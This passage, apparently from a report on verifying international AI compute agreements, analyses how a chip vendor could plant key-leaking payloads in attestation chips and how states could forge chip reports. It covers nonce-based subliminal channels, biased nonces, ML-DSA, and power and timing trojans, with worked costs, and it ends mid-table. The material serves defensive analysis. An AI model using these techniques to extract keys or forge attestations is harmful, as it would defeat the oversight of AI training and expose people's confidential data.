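A normal nonce has about 256 bits, far too many to search. For a 64-bit nonce, Pollard's kangaroo algorithm needs only about 2^33 steps, roughly the square root of the number of possibilities, and the researchers found that a decent laptop could do it. In the basic version of the attack, anyone could read the seed, but a more careful attacker could disguise the nonces using a key built into the device, so that nobody else could recover them. When the researchers published the attack, they knew of no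 case of its use.

The leak works even if the owner supplies a perfectly random seed, because the firmware only needs to read the seed and choose the nonces. An attestation chip would be an easier target. One signature made with a 64-bit nonce is enough to reveal the signing key, and the nonce's 64 bits could also carry part of another secret. If the signing code could read the chip's 256-bit device identity key, four reports could leak that key too.

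In *Engineering a backdoored bitcoin wallet*, Scott and Andersen (2024) built a complete version of a similar attack and ran it on Bitcoin's test network. Their wallet leaks a 256-bit seed in 10 signatures, or nearly 26 bits in each. The backdoor can arrive in a firmware update after the wallet has generated its keys. Block, the payments company where the two work, says in *Got your keys, got your coins* that the wallet spreads the seed across signatures with an erasure code, which adds redundancy so that the attacker can rebuild the whole seed even if some signatures are missing or out of order. This would help a vendor state that could intercept only some of a chip's reports.

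### Sending the key a few bits at a time

A chip can also leak its key through the narrower kind of subliminal channel, by trying random nonces until one produces a signature with the right hidden bits.

The chip and the vendor might share a secret key for a hash function to disguise the bits. The chip hashes r with this key and publishes the signature only if the first eight bits of the result match the next eight bits of its private key. Anyone without the shared key would see no pattern.

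Hiding b bits takes about 2^b attempts on average. To put a time on this, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2019), in *TPM-FAIL*, measured about 0.13 seconds for one ECDSA signature on a TPM built into an Intel chipset. At that speed, the cost of leaking a 256-bit key would be:

| Hidden bits per signature | Attempts per signature | Time per signature | Signatures to leak the key |
|---|---|---|---|
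| 1 | 2 | 0.3 seconds | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 2 seconds | 64 |
| 8 | 256 | 33 seconds | 32 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 2.4 hours | 16 |
| 32 | 4.3 billion | 18 years | 8 |

A delay of 33 seconds would be easy to notice, but a better design could avoid it. The number r doesn't depend on the message, so the chip can search for suitable nonces while it is idle. It can also search faster by computing kG and then adding G once to get (k + 1)G, because computing a new multiple from scratch takes several hundred similar steps. Trying 256 neighbouring nonces this way takes roughly as much computation as one or two ordinary signatures.

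The vendor can also stop collecting signatures before it has the whole key. After 24 signatures that leak eight bits each, it knows 192 bits of the key and can find the other 64 with the kangaroo algorithm. A chip that sends one signed report a day would leak enough bits in 24 days.

### Nonces that are slightly too small

A chip can leak its key through nonces that are mostly random. Suppose that in the toy scheme the nonces are always between 1 and 4, when they should range from 1 to 18. The signature (10, 12) on the digest 4 is then consistent with only four private keys: 2, 7, 12 and 16. A second signature from the chip, (6, 6) on the digest 8, is consistent with only 6, 7, 8 and 9. The private key must be 7, because it is the only key on both lists.

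The lists for a real key would be too long to write out, but the principle is the same. If the attacker knows l leading bits of each nonce, a wrong key has a one in 2^l chance of fitting any given signature. Once the known bits across all the signatures add up to slightly more than the length of the key, usually only the right key fits every signature. Mathematicians call the task of finding that key the hidden number problem.

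There are two main ways to solve it. Lattice methods turn the signatures into a grid of points in many dimensions and look for an unusually short distance between points, which reveals the key. They work with few signatures but need several known bits in each. Fourier analysis looks for a faint regular pattern across the signatures. It can use a much smaller bias but needs far more signatures.

*LadderLeak* (Aranha, Novaes and colleagues, 2021) used Fourier analysis to recover keys from only one known bit of each nonce. A timing flaw in OpenSSL, fixed in April 2020, let another program on the same computer detect this bit, the leading one, with more than 99% accuracy. The attack still worked when some of the bits were wrong, but it then needed more signatures.

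| Known bits per nonce | Key size | Signatures used | Where the result comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 bits | 537 million | Aranha and colleagues |
| 1 | 163 bits | 8.4 million | Aranha and colleagues |
| 2 | 163 bits | 1,024 | Aranha and colleagues |
| 4 | 256 bits | 78 | Moghimi and colleagues |
| 8 | 256 bits | 35 | Moghimi and colleagues |
| 12 | 256 bits | 23 | Moghimi and colleagues |

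The calculation for the 192-bit key took 113 hours on 2,304 processor threads. A single known bit is much less useful against the 256-bit keys that are now standard. Prosianoi (*Deterministic ECDSA on secp256k1*, 2026) estimates that an attack would need up to 2^47 signatures, about 140 trillion, although the number could be as low as 2^40. No attestation chip will produce that many signatures. With eight known bits, about a month of daily reports is enough.

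Anyone with 35 reports could exploit leading zeros in the nonces, and a Verifier could run the same attack as a test. A vendor could prevent both by replacing the zeros with bits that only it can calculate, such as bits from a keyed hash of the message. The attack would work just as well for the vendor, but the nonces would look random to everyone else.

PuTTY, a popular program for logging in to remote computers, had a bias of this kind by accident. In *On the Security of SSH Client Signatures*, Bäumer, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) found that PuTTY made each nonce from a 512-bit hash, so the first nine bits were always zero when it used the 521-bit curve P-521. They recovered the key from 58 signatures at least half the time, and from 60 every time. At nine bits each, 58 signatures supply 522 known bits, one more than the length of the key.

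Bäumer (2024) warned in *CVE-2024-31497* that installing the repaired version would not protect a P-521 key already used with the flawed one, because an attacker could still recover the key from about 60 old signatures. Attestation has the same problem, because a Verifier has good reason to keep years of signed reports.

### Do nonces derived by rule help?

PuTTY calculated each nonce from the private key and the message instead of using a random number generator. Many security experts recommend this method because it protects against bad random numbers. The usual version, a published procedure called RFC 6979, feeds both into a keyed hash function. EdDSA, a newer signature scheme, has a similar rule built in. Prosianoi examined 31 software implementations for Bitcoin's curve and found that 28 derive nonces this way by default, without adding randomness.

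An honest chip that followed such a rule would be safe from stuck bits or a Dual_EC_DRBG backdoor when it signed, provided its private key was sound. But Verbücheln points out that only someone with a device's private key can check whether it has followed the rule. A Verifier can't have that key, because it could then forge the chip's reports.

An outsider can make a weaker check by asking the chip to sign the same message twice. A chip that follows the rule will produce the same signature both times. Bäumer and colleagues tested remote-login programs this way. These programs normally sign something different on every connection, so the researchers built a server that made each program sign the same data repeatedly within one connection. A Verifier could try this by reusing a challenge, as long as the rest of the report, including the time and the certificate number, also stayed the same.

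A malicious chip could easily pass a test that checks whether it always gives the same signature for the same message. If it computes each nonce from the message and a secret it shares with the vendor, its signatures will be repeatable, and the vendor will need only one of them to find the key.

Prosianoi gives an extreme example of a bad rule, which generates nonces from a hash of the public key instead of the private key. The outputs meet the standard definition of pseudorandomness, which assumes that the observer doesn't have the public key. In practice everyone has it, so anyone who knows the rule can calculate a nonce and get the private key from one signature. The example is not an attack on RFC 6979, but it proves that nonces that are pseudorandom in the usual sense are not enough to make signatures secure.

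Repeated signing isn't proof of bad intent either. Bitcoin's main software discards some valid signatures and signs again until r is small enough to save a byte of storage. Prosianoi proves that this does not weaken the signatures if the ordinary signing rule is secure.

Deriving nonces by rule can also help attackers who measure a computer's power use. *Sleep Reveals the Nonce* (2026), a paper on such attacks, notes that an attacker can request the same signature many times and measure the same secret calculation each time. Averaging the measurements removes much of the noise.

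### How much freedom does ML-DSA leave?

The post-quantum signature standard ML-DSA has no elliptic curve nonce, but it does have a secret that plays the same part. Blain (2026), in *The Hint Weight of ML-DSA Signatures Is Key-Dependent*, sets out the procedure. The signer picks a long list of numbers, y, and uses it with the message to calculate a challenge, c. It then publishes

z = y + c·s₁,

where s₁ is part of the private key. If the result fails certain size checks, the signer discards it and starts again with a new y.

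Someone who knows y can subtract it from z to get c·s₁. The signature reveals c, so they can then usually find s₁ with ordinary algebra. In a simulation, Blain started with this product and a similar one for another part of the key. Recovering the rest took less than 40 seconds, and a verifier accepted all 20 test signatures made with the recovered key. A vendor that can predict y therefore has much the same advantage as one that can predict an ECDSA nonce.

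The standard allows signers to derive y from the key and message alone or to add fresh randomness, and both kinds of signature pass the same check. In the smallest version of ML-DSA, y is 1,024 numbers of 18 bits each. A vendor that already has the key can calculate y from a signature, so a chip could hide nearly 18,000 bits for the vendor in each signature, compared with about 256 for ECDSA.

An ML-DSA chip can also choose among valid signatures. Blain tested a signer that does this for an honest purpose, discarding signatures in which a particular public count is too high or too low because that count reveals a little about which key the signer is using. This took an average of 2.3 to 2.8 complete signing runs per published signature, and the results were valid under the unmodified standard. A malicious chip could hide one bit in each signature with slightly less work. The number of attempts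 varies even in an honest chip, so a few extra would be hard to notice.

### Leaking through power and radio

A chip can follow the nonce rule exactly, produce flawless signatures, and still leak its key physically.

Two 2009 papers by Lang Lin, Christof Paar and colleagues, *MOLES* and *Trojan Side-Channels*, describe how a trojan can leak a key through a chip's power use. The trojan is a small extra circuit whose power use depends on a key bit and on a pseudorandom sequence that the attacker knows. The circuit draws slightly more power whenever the current bit of the sequence matches the key bit. The difference is much smaller than the normal fluctuations in the chip's power use.

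The attacker adds up the power readings taken when the sequence has a 1 and subtracts those taken when it has a 0. Random fluctuations largely cancel, but the trojan's signal accumulates. If the signal is one hundredth as strong as the noise, then after a million readings the accumulated signal is about ten times the remaining noise, which is enough to read the bit reliably. At a million readings a second, reading a 256-bit key would take a little over four minutes. To someone who doesn't know the sequence, the extra power use looks like more noise.

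Becker and colleagues' second trojan used power in a similar way, but altered existing gates instead of adding a circuit. In both cases the attacker has to measure the chip's power supply or get close enough to pick up its electromagnetic emissions.

A chip with a radio can leak its key over a greater distance. Yier Jin, Yiorgos Makris and colleagues designed trojans that make a wireless encryption chip slightly change the strength or frequency of a transmission according to a bit of the key. These changes are similar in size to the normal manufacturing variation between unmodified chips of the same model, so each transmission stays within its specification. Data-centre chips don't normally have radio transmitters, so this method matters less for AI agreements unless the vendor can add one.

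Such trojans also exist in manufactured chips. Alexander Hepp and Georg Sigl put several, including one that leaks information through a side channel, into a cryptographic microcontroller based on RISC-V, an open processor design. They had the cooperation of the chip's designers, as a vendor state would. *CRESS* (Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) uses the chip as a case study for a system that scores hardware attacks, based partly on where the attacker sits in the supply chain and how much access the attack requires.

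### TPM-FAIL: a leak through timing

A chip's response times can leak its key over a network, so an attacker doesn't need a receiver near the chip. Moghimi and colleagues found that two kinds of TPM accidentally leaked keys through their response times. One was Intel's, which runs as firmware on a small separate processor, and the other was a dedicated chip from STMicroelectronics.

Both TPMs signed faster when the nonce began with zeros, because they multiplied G by the nonce one part at a time, starting from its leading bits, and skipped any zeros at the start. Intel's TPM handled the bits in groups of four. The first group was all zeros in about one signature in 16, which made those signatures noticeably faster.

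The researchers requested many signatures and kept only the fast ones. The nonces for these signatures all began with zeros, which let the researchers find the key with a lattice method. On Intel's TPM, they needed 78 signatures whose nonces began with four zero bits. Collecting these took about 16 times as many requests, or 1,248.

| TPM | What the attacker could do | Signatures requested | Time to collect them |
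|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Control the operating system | 1,248 | 4 minutes |
| Intel | Run an ordinary program | 15,042 | 18 minutes |
| Intel | Connect over a local network | 44,032 | 5 hours |
| STMicroelectronics | Control the operating system | 39,980 | 80 minutes |

The network attack targeted a server that provided secure remote access and proved its identity with an attestation key in its TPM. The attackers connected repeatedly and timed the replies. In another test, on the machine itself, they used the TPM's "quote" command, which produces an attestation, and recovered a signing key for a different signature scheme after 1,040 signatures.

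The STMicroelectronics chip had FIPS 140-2 certification and had passed a Common Criteria evaluation that specifically required resistance to timing attacks. Intel traced its flaw to an outdated version of one of its encryption libraries. Moghimi and colleagues reported the flaw on 1 February 2019, and Intel released a fix on 12 November. STMicroelectronics supplied a new version of its chip, which resisted the attack when the researchers tested it in September. A TPM from Nuvoton took the same time for every ECDSA signature, which shows the problem was avoidable.

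*Minerva*, a website about a related flaw in smartcards, gives another example. The documentation for certain Athena cards listed "secure" and "fast" signing functions, with a warning that the fast ones were not protected against power analysis and were not for secure data. The researchers suspected that the vulnerable cards used the fast functions anyway, and the vendor confirmed it.

A vendor could deliberately make the chip skip leading zeros and plausibly deny it, because skipping them is a natural way to save time. However, anyone who can time the chip could exploit the leak. A more careful vendor could use a secret sequence, as the 2009 power trojans did, to encode the key in tiny delays to the chip's replies. Only someone with the sequence could then recover the key, although network delays would increase the number of replies needed.

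### What does each route require?

| Route | What the vendor state needs | Who else could use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce computed from a shared secret | 1 signature | Anyone who extracts the secret from a chip |
| Young and Yung's linked nonces | 2 signatures | Nobody |
| Choosing signatures that carry 8 bits | 24 to 32 signatures | Anyone who extracts the secret from a chip |
| Nonces with 8 leading zeros | About 35 signatures | Anyone who sees the signatures |
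| Response times, as in *TPM-FAIL* | Over 1,000 signatures, each with its timing | Anyone who can time the chip |
| Power use, as in *MOLES* | A receiver beside the chip | Anyone nearby who extracts the sequence |

Leaking the key through signatures suits a vendor state that is also the Verifier, because the Prover has to send it the reports anyway. The state doesn't need an agent in the data centre or an unusual network connection, and it can wait years before using what it has collected. A vendor that is neither Prover nor Verifier has to obtain copies of the reports, which is easy if the parties publish them and harder if they encrypt them in transit, but one or two signatures may be enough.

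Power is much harder for a foreign Verifier to measure than timing. Someone would have to place equipment near the chip, perhaps by hiding it in a power supply or bringing it to an inspection, and then get the recordings out. Even with timing, a Verifier that receives a few reports a day would take more than 30 years to collect the 44,032 signatures used in the network attack. It could collect them faster only if the Prover let it send requests more often.

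A vendor state that is also the Prover has none of these difficulties. It owns the building, can connect any equipment to the chip's power supply, and can request hundreds of signatures a minute from its own machine.

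## What could a vendor state forge or read?

A vendor state with a stolen signing key can forge a chip's reports, but it usually can't decrypt sessions it has already recorded, because each session uses fresh keys. A predictable random number generator is more dangerous because it can expose both signing keys and session keys.

### Why a signing key doesn't open old recordings

Two devices usually agree on a session key with a Diffie–Hellman exchange. Each picks a secret random number, sends the other a public value computed from it, and combines its own secret with the value it receives. A small example uses powers of 5 modulo 23:

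- The chip picks 3 and sends 5³ modulo 23, which is 10.
- The host processor picks 9 and sends 5⁹ modulo 23, which is 11.
- The chip computes 11³ and the host computes 10⁹. Modulo 23, both get 20, and they derive the session keys from this number.

The chip signs its public value so that the host knows where it came from, but the signing key isn't used to calculate the shared secret, 20. An eavesdropper with the signing key and a full recording of the session would still need one of the private numbers, 3 or 9, and both devices delete these after the session.

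Suppose the eavesdropper knows that the chip's weakened generator can produce only 3, 8 or 15. The matching public values are 10, 16 and 19. The chip sent 10, so its secret was 3, and the eavesdropper can compute 11³ to get the session key. This works even if the host's generator is sound and the recording is years old.

In some older protocols, one device picks the session key and encrypts it with the other's long-term public key, so anyone who later gets the matching private key can decrypt every recorded session.

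A thief who has only the signing key can still read data by getting between the two devices as they set up a session. The thief agrees on a separate key with each device, signs in the chip's name and passes the messages along. To do this, the thief must control the connection at the time.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, argues that a government could use the law to make a cloud company provide access to the connection and a chipmaker hand over the keys. The author thinks Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root keys of the processors they sell, but calls this speculative. The essay's example of a legal tool is the national security letter, a US demand for records that the recipient must keep secret. US law limits these letters to certain customer and financial records, so a demand for signing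 keys would probably need some other legal power. A state with such a power over the chipmaker would not need a hardware trojan.

### What each payload exposes

The table assumes that the chip signs with ECDSA, except in the row about RSA, and that each session uses fresh keys.

| Payload | What the vendor state must observe | Can it forge reports? | Can it read recorded sessions? |
|---|---|---|---|
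| Factory copy of the signing key | Nothing | Yes | No |
| Hint hidden in an RSA public key | The chip's certificate | Yes | No |
| Key leaked through signatures | 1 to 35 signatures, depending on the method | Yes | Only if the chip leaks session secrets too |
| Key leaked through timing | Over 1,000 signatures, each with its timing | Yes | No |
| Generator with only 32 free bits | One signature to forge; the exchange and the encrypted data to read | Yes | Yes |
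| Dual_EC_DRBG | About 32 bytes of raw output, then the same as above | Yes | Yes |
| Young and Yung's linked session keys | The public values from consecutive sessions, and the encrypted data | Only if the chip makes its attestation keys this way too | Yes, except the first |

Reading encrypted data takes more access than forging attestations. The vendor state would need a copy of the encrypted data, and on an H100 much of that data travels only between the GPU and the host processor inside one server, so someone would have to put recording equipment in the machine. Data from distant users crosses networks that an intelligence agency might tap, but the host processor normally supplies the random numbers for those connections, so a backdoor in the GPU's generator would not expose them. A state whose companies make both chips could weaken both generators. NVIDIA, which makes the GPU, and Intel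 and AMD, which make host processors, are all American companies.

### The vendor state as Prover

Suppose two rival states have agreed to declare every training run of more than one million chip-hours. The Prover has registered a data centre with 10,000 chips. Each chip can run for 720 hours in a 30-day month, so the Prover has to account for 7.2 million chip-hours. The Verifier has a registry of the chips' public keys and regularly sends each chip a fresh challenge, to which the chip replies with a signed, numbered report of its workload and hours.

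If the Prover's own industry makes the chips, the Prover can secretly train a model on 4,000 of them for the month, which takes 2.88 million chip-hours. A separate computer can use copies of the 4,000 signing keys to report falsely that the chips were answering users' questions.

Fresh challenges don't expose this lie, because the computer can sign a new challenge as easily as the chip can. The registry doesn't help either, since the keys belong to registered chips. The report numbers have no gaps, the hours add up, and an inspector who counts the chips will find all 10,000.

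The Verifier's best chance is to measure something physical. If the Prover had reported the chips as idle, a power meter would probably be enough. If each chip draws 700 watts in training and 100 when idle, the secret run would add 2.4 megawatts to the building's consumption. A claim that the chips were serving users would be harder to disprove from power alone, because chips doing that are also busy. But in a training run, thousands of chips exchange large amounts of data with one another, while chips serving users mostly work in smaller groups. A network meter might detect the difference, provided the Prover can't tamper with it.

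The Prover could also move the 4,000 chips to a secret site and leave the computer behind to reply in their place. A location check based on reply delay would pass, because the replies would come from the declared building. A physical count would show that the chips were missing.

A state with its own chip industry could more simply build chips and never register them, which requires no payload. Attestation reveals nothing about a chip that nobody asks to attest, so the Verifier would have to track the factories' output or look for hidden data centres.

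### The vendor state as Verifier

Suppose the Prover bought its 10,000 chips from the Verifier's industry. If the chips' random number generators are weak, the Verifier can read the Prover's confidential data wherever it can record the traffic. None of the safeguards would reveal this, because the chips' reports are all true, the keys and counts are correct, and eavesdropping doesn't change the data centre's power use or traffic. The Prover might learn of it only from a leak, or from the Verifier acting on something it should not have known.

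The Verifier could also use a stolen signing key to fabricate a violation. It might produce a report that one chip spent 720 hours on an undeclared training run, and accuse the Prover of deleting the original. In the missile shell game, Moscow could likewise have invented reports of extra missiles if it had held the sensors' keys. A fresh challenge does not protect the Prover, because the Verifier chooses the challenge.

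The numbering may help a little. If the forged report has number 58 and the Prover has kept a different report with that number, the two together prove that something is wrong, but not which report is genuine. The Prover would be safer if it also signed every report before sending it, with a key made on its own equipment, and the two sides agreed to disregard reports without that signature. If the Prover refused to sign an embarrassing report, the other side would see a gap in the numbering.

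Physical records can clear an innocent Prover. If the Verifier claimed that 4,000 idle chips were training, those chips should have drawn an extra 2.4 megawatts, and a meter that both sides trust would show that they didn't. An accusation about a single chip is harder to rebut, because 600 watts could easily go unnoticed among the normal fluctuations in a data centre's power use. But one chip can't do a million chip-hours of training in a month, so the Verifier would have to forge reports from at least 1,389 chips to allege a violation of this agreement.

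A Prover that has cheated can exploit even a suspected backdoor by dismissing genuine reports as the vendor's forgeries. The designers of the test-ban sensors worried about a similar excuse, that a defector had used the key.

### The vendor state as supplier to both sides

A third state that sells chips to both rivals has no official part in the exchange of reports. If the Verifier sends a fresh challenge each time, the vendor state has to see that challenge and get its own answer accepted in place of the genuine chip's to pass off a forged report as a live reply. If the genuine chip also replies, the Verifier receives two answers to one challenge and knows that someone else has the key.

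The vendor can issue valid certificates for any number of chips that don't exist, but the Verifier will reject them if it accepts only keys in the registry, which both rivals compiled when they installed the chips. A forger would then have to get false keys into the registry or use the keys of chips already in it.

The vendor could also skip the live exchange and leak a forged report of cheating to the other side or to the press. The accused state's best defences are its own signature on every genuine report and jointly trusted power and network records, as they are against a dishonest Verifier. If the vendor gives one rival the keys, that rival can cheat as if it had made the chips itself.

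A vendor state that supplies both sides may find it more useful to read their data secretly than to forge reports. Forging a report risks exposing the backdoor and losing both customers, while eavesdropping can continue for years. To eavesdrop, the state would still have to record the encrypted data, which may be harder if it has no inspectors in either country.

### What researchers did with stolen keys

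In autumn 2025, researchers used two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, to take attestation keys from ordinary servers and impersonate trusted machines. Both attacks required physical access to the server, and neither involved a planted payload. They are relevant to payloads because a forged signature works equally well however the forger got the key.

The targets were trusted execution environments (TEEs), protected parts of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Intel's SGX protects individual programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. Most of the figures below come from the Ritual essay.

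| | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 30 September 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Time | Under 45 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Systems | Intel SGX on servers with DDR4 memory | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with newer DDR5 memory |

Chuang, Seto and colleagues note in *TEE.fail* that earlier work put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand equipment that a hobbyist could use.

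The extracted Intel key has much the same role as the H100's device identity key. Anyone holding it could certify their own attestation keys and then sign any SGX or TDX report, on any computer. Intel's standard check gave one forged TDX report the highest trust level, "UpToDate", even though its measurements were nonsensical. A careful Verifier would also compare the measurements with approved values and reject that report, but a forger can copy the approved values.

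TEE.fail also affected NVIDIA's attestation, although the researchers stole no key from an NVIDIA chip. They passed off a genuine GPU attestation from another computer as their own and used the forged Intel report to make the machine presenting it appear trustworthy. They then ran two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, without TEE protection while still passing NVIDIA's attestation check. In an AI agreement, a Prover could likewise present one machine's genuine GPU report as evidence about another.

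WireTap shows how a forged report can expose data. It demonstrates its attack on four blockchain networks, including Secret Network. The researchers used a forged attestation to join Secret Network's test version, which accepted their machine as trusted and sent it the network's secret seed, so they didn't have to break any encryption. Chuang and colleagues later obtained Secret Network's master key a different way, by extracting a private key directly from a protected program, so protecting attestation keys alone would not have been enough.

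Chuang and colleagues also examined BuilderNet, a system that assembles transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars each month. They showed that a dishonest operator could see other users' pending transactions and trade ahead of them undetected. According to the Ritual essay, they demonstrated this on an instance that was not in live use.

A Prover that owns the hardware could try to forge reports from foreign-made chips in this way, without the vendor's help. If every chip has its own registered key, the work grows with the number of chips. Extracting 4,000 keys at 15 minutes each would take 1,000 hours, whereas a vendor that kept copies would have all of them from the start. A vendor state acting as the Verifier usually can't access the hardware once it is in a rival's data centre, so a planted payload would be much more valuable to it.

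### Fixes and later attacks

Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the problem in existing processors. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and to Xeon 6, but says that Intel doesn't promise to prevent such physical attacks. Intel also told the researchers that it can't update the memory encryption with microcode, the low-level instructions it can change after selling a processor. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations because it also excludes physical attacks. NVIDIA does the same, according to Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), which criticizes all three companies for not making the exclusion prominent.

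An older version of SGX for personal computers resisted this kind of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a hardware fix is not realistic and proposes that organisations vouch for machines they keep in well-guarded places. Intel has published a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting location checks and lists of approved processors.

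Operator endorsements are useful to a customer who trusts Google or Microsoft to guard its data centers. Between rival states, the operator is the Prover, the party under suspicion, so its endorsement adds little. A list of approved processors could still help if both sides drew it up during joint inspections, but the Verifier would also need seals or cameras to know that nobody had opened the machines afterwards.

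Two attacks from 2026 don't need physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, which lets a malicious cloud host read and change protected memory on AMD servers and forge their attestation reports. The researchers reported a success rate of 100%. Under an AI agreement, the Prover would be the host. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used software alone to extract the root secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. Nothing suggests that AMD introduced the underlying flaws on purpose, but a vendor state could choose to leave such a flaw unrepaired.

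### NVIDIA's location checks

Control of attestation is already disputed in the chip trade. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out its GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The stated purpose is to let them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. The software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. It had been largely optional, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the change came a day before NVIDIA's chief executive faced questions in Congress about advanced chips reaching China.

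The signed part of Fleet Intelligence covers less than the announcement might suggest. According to NVIDIA's technical description, the chip signs the usual measurements of its firmware and configuration, and an NVIDIA service marks them as a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. The software also collects data on power, temperature and errors. The signed measurements NVIDIA describes do not include location. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, citing Reuters, says the software estimates location from the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers, about as precisely as ordinary internet geolocation.

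Only Blackwell and newer chips support the signed check in this software. According to NVIDIA's technical documentation page *RPM Installation*, H100s and other Hopper chips run the software without attestation. For those chips, the operator controls the computer that produces the data and might be able to falsify it.

A stronger location check would have the chip sign a reply to a timed signal from a server at a known place. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the speed of light then limits how far away the chip can be. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds must have come from within 1,500 kilometres of the server. But the timing only limits the location of the device that signed the reply, so a smuggler with a chip's key could leave a small computer in Malaysia to answer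 while the chip ran in China.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying each GPU by its physical characteristics instead of a stored key. The method correctly recognised up to 100% of GPUs in small tests. It could make stolen keys less useful to smugglers, although a vendor state might still try to imitate a fingerprint.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, favours timed signals backed by physical inspections, but warns that location checks have significant shortcomings. It recommends that a trusted third party, certified by the US government, run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. That would separate the checks from NVIDIA's commercial interests, but it would do much less to reassure a foreign state worried about US intelligence agencies.

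### The Chip Security Act and China's objections

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require location checks. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three ways to comply: facility inspections, statements from companies, or timed signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him that the company could meet the requirements. NVIDIA has not confirmed this.

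In November, senators were considering the Chip Security Act and two other chip security bills for the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a set of chip export measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to attach three bills. The Chip Security Act is probably one of them, but it was not law as of 5 December.

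The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the act, argues that it differs from the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government scheme for reading private communications. The fund says that location software could not see what a chip was computing, and that companies would run the checks themselves and tell the government only after confirming a diversion. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of routine surveillance, but it doesn't address a hidden payload, which would not have to follow the published rules, or a government that can coerce the company running the checks.

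More than a year earlier, China's cyber regulator had met NVIDIA over "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip for the Chinese market, as Schneier reported in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025). The regulator said US experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. The statement Schneier quotes doesn't name the experts or give technical evidence.

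When NVIDIA introduced its monitoring service in December 2025, it called the service optional and said its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. Requiring some customers to install location software doesn't contradict the claim about its GPUs, because the software runs on the host computer. NVIDIA has published the source code of the program that customers install, so they can check which data it collects. But the code doesn't show how the GPU generates its keys or chooses the nonces in its signatures.

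## Can tests or inspection find such a payload?

Tests can catch a poorly designed payload but not a well-designed one. Inspectors who take chips apart can find altered circuits, although some altered circuits look exactly like unaltered ones under an electron microscope. Neither testing nor inspection can show whether a factory kept a copy of a key.

### Outputs that look normal

Cryptographers define "looks normal" with a game. A referee tosses a coin to choose between an honest chip and a rigged one, then gives the tester the chosen chip's outputs. The tester knows how an honest chip should work and has to say which one this is. The tester's advantage is the size of the difference

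P(answers "rigged" if the chip is rigged) − P(answers "rigged" if the chip is honest).

Blind guessing has an advantage of 0, and a perfect test has an advantage of 1. The outputs look normal if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over every fixed power of the key length.

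For example, a tester might answer "rigged" whenever an output repeats. Against a generator with 32 free bits, this test has an advantage of about one half after 77,000 outputs, but only about one in a million after 100.

Becker and colleagues' generator passed NIST's statistical suite, and even a better suite, if a laboratory can run it, will pass some generators that their maker can predict. One example is a counter encrypted with AES, whose output anyone with the key can predict. To reject it while accepting sound generators, a suite would have to distinguish AES output from random bits. A quick test that did this would be an attack on AES, and nobody has published a practical one.

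Samples of output are a poor guide to randomness even when nobody has tampered with the generator. Under NIST's standards, a string counts as fully random if each bit has at least 1 − 2⁻³² bits of entropy. NIST accepts, in a report on this definition, that analysing a generator or a sample of its output generally cannot confirm such a level. If independent bits fell short by exactly 2⁻³², the more common value would appear about 50.000000008% of the time. A tester would need about 4 × 10¹⁹ bits before that bias was as large as the typical chance variation. Collecting them at 800 megabytes a second would take 190 years.

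### What a watchdog can catch

In kleptography, a tester is called a watchdog, and the several kinds of watchdog differ in what they can access. An offline watchdog is like a laboratory that has the specification and can run the chip as often as it likes before anyone uses it. An online watchdog also sees the messages the chip sends and receives in real use. An omniscient watchdog has the user's secrets too, including private keys.

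An offline watchdog is good at checking calculations with only one right answer, such as a hash. If the chip gets 1% of inputs wrong, 500 random trials have a 99.3% chance of finding a mistake. But a chip that fails on only one secret 128-bit input would almost certainly pass billions of trials. An online watchdog can catch the mistake when someone sends that input, if it can compute the right answer itself.

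A random output has no single correct value to check against. The offline watchdog can run the chip many times and look for repeated outputs. Finding none rules out a very small set of possible outputs, but not a larger set that the vendor can predict.

| Payload | Offline | Online | Omniscient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator with 32 free bits and readable output | Yes, from repeats | Yes | Yes |
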